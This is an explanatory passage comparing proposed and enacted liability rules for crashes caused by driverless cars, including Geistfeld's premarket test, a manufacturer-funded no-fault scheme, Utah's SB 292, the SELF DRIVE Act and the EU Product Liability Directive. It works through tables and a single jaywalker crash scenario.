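Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposes deciding whether driving software is safe enough before any crash happens. According to *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019), a manufacturer would not be liable under his proposal for the design of its driving software if testing before launch showed that the cars drive at least twice as safely as conventional ones and the manufacturer warned consumers about the remaining risk. The protection covers software that works as intended, so a person injured because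 of a faulty sensor could still sue. Geistfeld intends the rule to last only until self-driving cars are normal.

The argument for the rule is that one piece of software drives the whole fleet. A person's driving record contains too few crashes to show much about how well they drive, but a fleet can produce enough data to judge its software directly. Courts would also not have to decide what a better design might have looked like.

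Testing for deaths would take a very long time. Marchant and Bazzi cite a RAND estimate that a car would need at least 275 million test miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver. The estimate uses a statistical rule of thumb that if nobody dies in *n* miles, we can be 95% confident that the true death rate is below 3/*n*. For 275 million miles, 3/*n* is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American average. Showing half that rate would take 550 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven about 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, more than seven years after it began selling rides. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles might suffice, but then a car could pass by causing fewer minor injuries even if it killed more people.

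Abraham and Rabin think Geistfeld's standard is too easy to meet, citing forecasts that driverless cars will prevent 80% to 90% of crashes. They point out that a chainsaw's guard can be defective even if it makes the saw twice as safe as having no guard. Suppose a fleet causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, and a cheap software change would prevent half of the remaining ones. Under Geistfeld's rule, the manufacturer could skip the change without owing damages.

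Another weakness is that pedestrians and guests in the car never receive the warning, as Marchant and Bazzi observe, though it may be fair to hold a buyer to a risk she knew about. The rule is also more lenient than the one applied to human drivers, whose good records don't excuse a careless crash.

### A fund that manufacturers pay for

Abraham and Rabin would replace most lawsuits with a no-fault scheme they call Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility. They model it on workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work without proof of carelessness, and workers give up the right to sue. Congress would create a national fund, and manufacturers would pay into it, at first according to their market share and later according to how often and how badly their cars injured people.

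An injured person would only have to show that the injury arose from the operation of a driverless car. The fund would pay all medical costs except small co-payments, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries. The family of someone killed could receive up to $1 million. Ordinary insurance would handle property damage. Victims could still sue for punitive damages if a manufacturer behaved outrageously.

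The scheme should cost much less to run than the courts. In older studies that Abraham and Rabin cite, legal fees took about 45 cents of every dollar spent on lawsuits over car crashes, while a true no-fault scheme would lose about seven cents to such costs. A manufacturer that pays even for crashes it can't yet prevent also has a reason to look for ways to prevent them.

The scheme would start only when 25% of registered vehicles could drive themselves without a person ready to take over. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so more than 70 million would have to be driverless. Waymo's fleet was 4,488 cars in November 2026. Abraham and Rabin describe 25% as a placeholder, and they want ordinary tort law to apply until driverless cars are a substantial part of traffic. But a robotaxi can drive several times as far in a year as a private car, so driverless cars could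 account for a quarter of driving long before they reached a quarter of registrations.

Careless victims are a harder problem. Abraham and Rabin suggest that if a pedestrian steps directly in front of a car, his injury might not count as arising from the car's operation, and he would receive nothing. They expect such cases to be rare. They also accept that there is a powerful objection to paying a drunk driver who hits a driverless car, and suggest excluding extremely careless victims if the driverless car hardly contributed to the crash. Another vehicle started most of the known serious crashes involving Waymo's cars in 2026, so such disputes might be common while people still drive. Each one would bring back arguments about fault that the fund is meant to avoid.

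### Damages paid to the state

Shavell proposes that, in a future where every car drives itself, the payments go to the state instead of the injured person. Suppose two such cars collide and each owner loses $100,000. Without liability, each owner bears half of the $200,000 total. If each manufacturer must compensate the other car's owner and includes the expected cost in the price of its cars, each owner in effect pays for the other's loss instead of her own, which is still half of the total. This helps explain why Shavell thinks strict manufacturer liability would leave accident risks about where they would be without any liability.

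Now suppose each side bears its own loss and also pays the state $100,000 for the other's. Each side then faces the full $200,000, so buyers have a reason to pay for every safety feature worth its cost.

Injured people would have to rely on their own insurance. This might work in a country where everyone has good health and disability cover, but an uninsured American pedestrian could be left with nothing even after the company had paid in full. The state would also have to find out about the crashes. Injured people currently do much of that work because they hope for compensation, and would have little reason to if the money went to somebody else.

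### Utah's limits on liability

American regulators have generally asked more of driverless-car companies than of ordinary drivers. Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* gives crash reporting and higher insurance minimums as examples, and suggests this is partly because burdening a few fleets is politically easier than burdening tens of millions of car owners. Utah took the opposite approach to liability in the Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), or SB 292, which took effect on 6 May 2026 and expires on 1 July 2030 unless renewed. Legislators passed it in just over three weeks, according to FastDemocracy's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026).

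The law creates a simple claim for anyone injured by a car that was driving itself. The injured person must prove that the automated system was engaged and was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The car's registered owner or the company that dispatched it pays. Payment is capped at $100,000, including legal costs and fees, and a court may reduce it if the injured person or someone else was partly at fault. Anyone who recovers money this way gives up every other civil claim over the crash.

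Someone with larger losses could reject this route and sue the manufacturer, but the law bars negligence suits against manufacturers and software developers, so the computer driver rule could not apply to them. To win a product liability case, the injured person must show both that a feasible alternative design existed and that the system causes more injuries overall than human drivers doing a similar task. The manufacturer also wins if its system reduces injuries overall, or if it kept up with the best feasible technical knowledge when it made the product. Punitive damages are unavailable in either case. Compensation for pain and similar losses can't exceed $1 million, except for deaths.

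Suppose a faulty update makes one company's cars run red lights for a week, but the fleet still injures fewer people than human drivers do. A passenger who loses both legs could recover at most $100,000. If a careless delivery driver had injured her in the same way, his employer could owe her millions. She would also have to prove how the fleet's safety compares with that of human drivers, and most companies don't publish how far their cars drive.

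The limit is closer to the record for human drivers than any of the academic proposals are. The table compares it with Blincoe and colleagues' estimates of what motor insurance pays towards medical costs and lost work.

| Severity of injury | Losses per person | Motor insurance pays on average | Most that Utah's no-fault claim could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $5,400 | 86% | 100% |
| Moderate | $45,300 | 69% | 100% |
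| Serious | $201,000 | 58% | 50% |
| Severe | $535,000 | 27% | 19% |
| Critical | $796,200 | 18% | 13% |

The comparison is rough because the insurance averages include people who had nobody to claim against, and Utah's maximum must also cover pain and legal fees. But in both columns, people with small injuries recover most of their losses and people with grave ones recover very little. Drivers leave losses uncovered mainly because they run out of money, while Utah's law creates a similar shortfall by limiting what companies owe, even though they could pay more.

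In *Utah approves legal framework for driverless cars to attract companies*, Cabrera quotes the bill's sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, as saying that the bill gives injured people a way to recover compensation and companies "some business certainty". Both claims are fair. A person with a broken wrist, for example, will probably find it easier to get paid in Utah than in most other states. A lower cap on damages is harder to justify as a way to attract safer cars, because a company whose cars rarely hurt anyone would owe little even without the cap.

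### Bills in Congress

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require manufacturers to write a *safety case*, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the automated system does not pose an unreasonable risk. States could no longer ban the sale of a system that had one. However, the bill as introduced says that meeting this requirement "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so an injured person could still bring an ordinary claim. A safety case might even help her if her lawyer could obtain it and find a risk the company had overlooked.

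The bill would also require every manufacturer to report its driverless miles each quarter until five years after the final rule. These reports would matter for any law that compares fleets with human drivers, because an injured person in Utah can't show that a system is more dangerous per mile without knowing how many miles it has driven.

Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the industry supports the bill and unions have resisted it. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Earlier versions from 2017 and 2021 never became law. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* suggests Congress could include this one in a larger transport bill.

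A Senate bill from August 2026, the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, would bar common-law claims that a manufacturer should have built or equipped a vehicle to a higher standard than federal rules require. This is close to what the Chamber of Commerce wants from the court in the Benavides appeal. The effect on driverless cars is hard to predict, because federal standards don't yet set out how well a car must drive itself. If Congress passed both bills, courts might have to decide whether a safety case is the standard that a manufacturer doesn't have to exceed.

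### Easier proof in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims easier to prove and treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is installed in a car or delivered over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. This avoids the American difficulty over defects that arise after the sale.

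The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect was likely, and the company can then try to rebut the presumption.

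The directive's effect on claims for road crashes may be mostly indirect. In France and Germany, for example, an injured pedestrian can usually claim from the car's insurer without proving that anybody drove carelessly. The directive should then help the insurer recover its money from the manufacturer. It could matter more for other AI products that injure people, because compulsory insurance doesn't cover most of them.

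The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over the careless use or supply of an AI system by letting courts presume in some cases that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on each country's law.

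### One crash under every rule

Suppose a driverless car travelling at a lawful speed hits a jaywalker whom an alert human driver would probably have hit too. He loses $500,000, with $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $100,000 for a permanent injury. Where a rule lets a court reduce his damages for his own carelessness, we assume a 40% reduction. The top row shows what he could expect to recover from an ordinary driver with California's minimum insurance.

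| Rule | What the man must prove | Who pays | What he receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver with $30,000 of cover | Careless driving | Driver's insurer | Probably nothing, at most about $30,000 |
| Current American product liability | A defect, usually by showing a better design | Manufacturer | $300,000 if he succeeds, otherwise nothing |
| Computer driver | That an attentive person would have avoided him | Manufacturer | Nothing, unless he proves a defect instead |
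| Reasonable computer, first stage | That a reasonable person would have avoided him | Manufacturer | Nothing |
| Reasonable computer, second stage | That a good machine would have avoided him | Manufacturer | $300,000 if he succeeds, otherwise nothing |
| British system | That the car caused the accident | Car's insurer | $300,000 |
| Geistfeld's premarket test | A malfunction, if the car passed the test | Manufacturer | Nothing, if the software worked as intended |
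| Manufacturers' fund | That the injury arose from the car's operation | Fund paid for by manufacturers | About $500,000, or nothing if he stepped directly in front of the car |
| Shavell's payment to the state | Nothing | The company, which pays the state $500,000 | Nothing from the company |
| EU directive | A defect, with help from presumptions | Manufacturer | $300,000 if he succeeds, otherwise nothing |
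| Utah's no-fault claim | That the system was engaged and was a proximate cause | Owner or dispatcher | $60,000 to $100,000 |

Where the result falls in the range for Utah depends on whether a court subtracts the man's share of the fault from the $100,000 limit or from his full losses. The SELF DRIVE Act as introduced would not change the result under current product liability law.

A human driver who could not have avoided the man owes him nothing, however rich or well insured she is. The manufacturer would also owe him nothing under the computer driver rule, the first stage of Abbott's proposal or Geistfeld's test. If an alert person would have stopped, the man's claim would be worth $300,000, of which the human driver's insurer would pay $30,000. The manufacturer would owe the full $300,000 under the computer driver rule and the first stage of Abbott's proposal, but still nothing under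 Geistfeld's test.

None of these rules sets out to match the human record, and most of them exceed or ignore it.

| Rule | Relation to the human enforcement record | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Current American product liability | Ignores it | Proving a defect can cost more than a small claim is worth |
| Computer driver | Exceeds it, because the manufacturer can pay | The standard stays at a human level as machines improve |
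| Reasonable computer | Exceeds it, and later raises the standard for people too | The second stage may excuse mistakes that any attentive person would avoid |
| British system | Exceeds it | The insurer bears the cost if it can't prove a defect |
| Geistfeld's premarket test | Ignores it, and is often more lenient | A manufacturer can leave a known weakness uncorrected |
| Manufacturers' fund | Exceeds it | Manufacturers may pay for crashes that careless people cause |
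| Shavell's payment to the state | Ignores it | Injured people without insurance may get nothing |
| EU directive | Ignores it | Results depend on how readily courts presume a defect |
| Utah's law | Exceeds it for small injuries, roughly matches it for grave ones | People with the worst injuries bear most of their losses |
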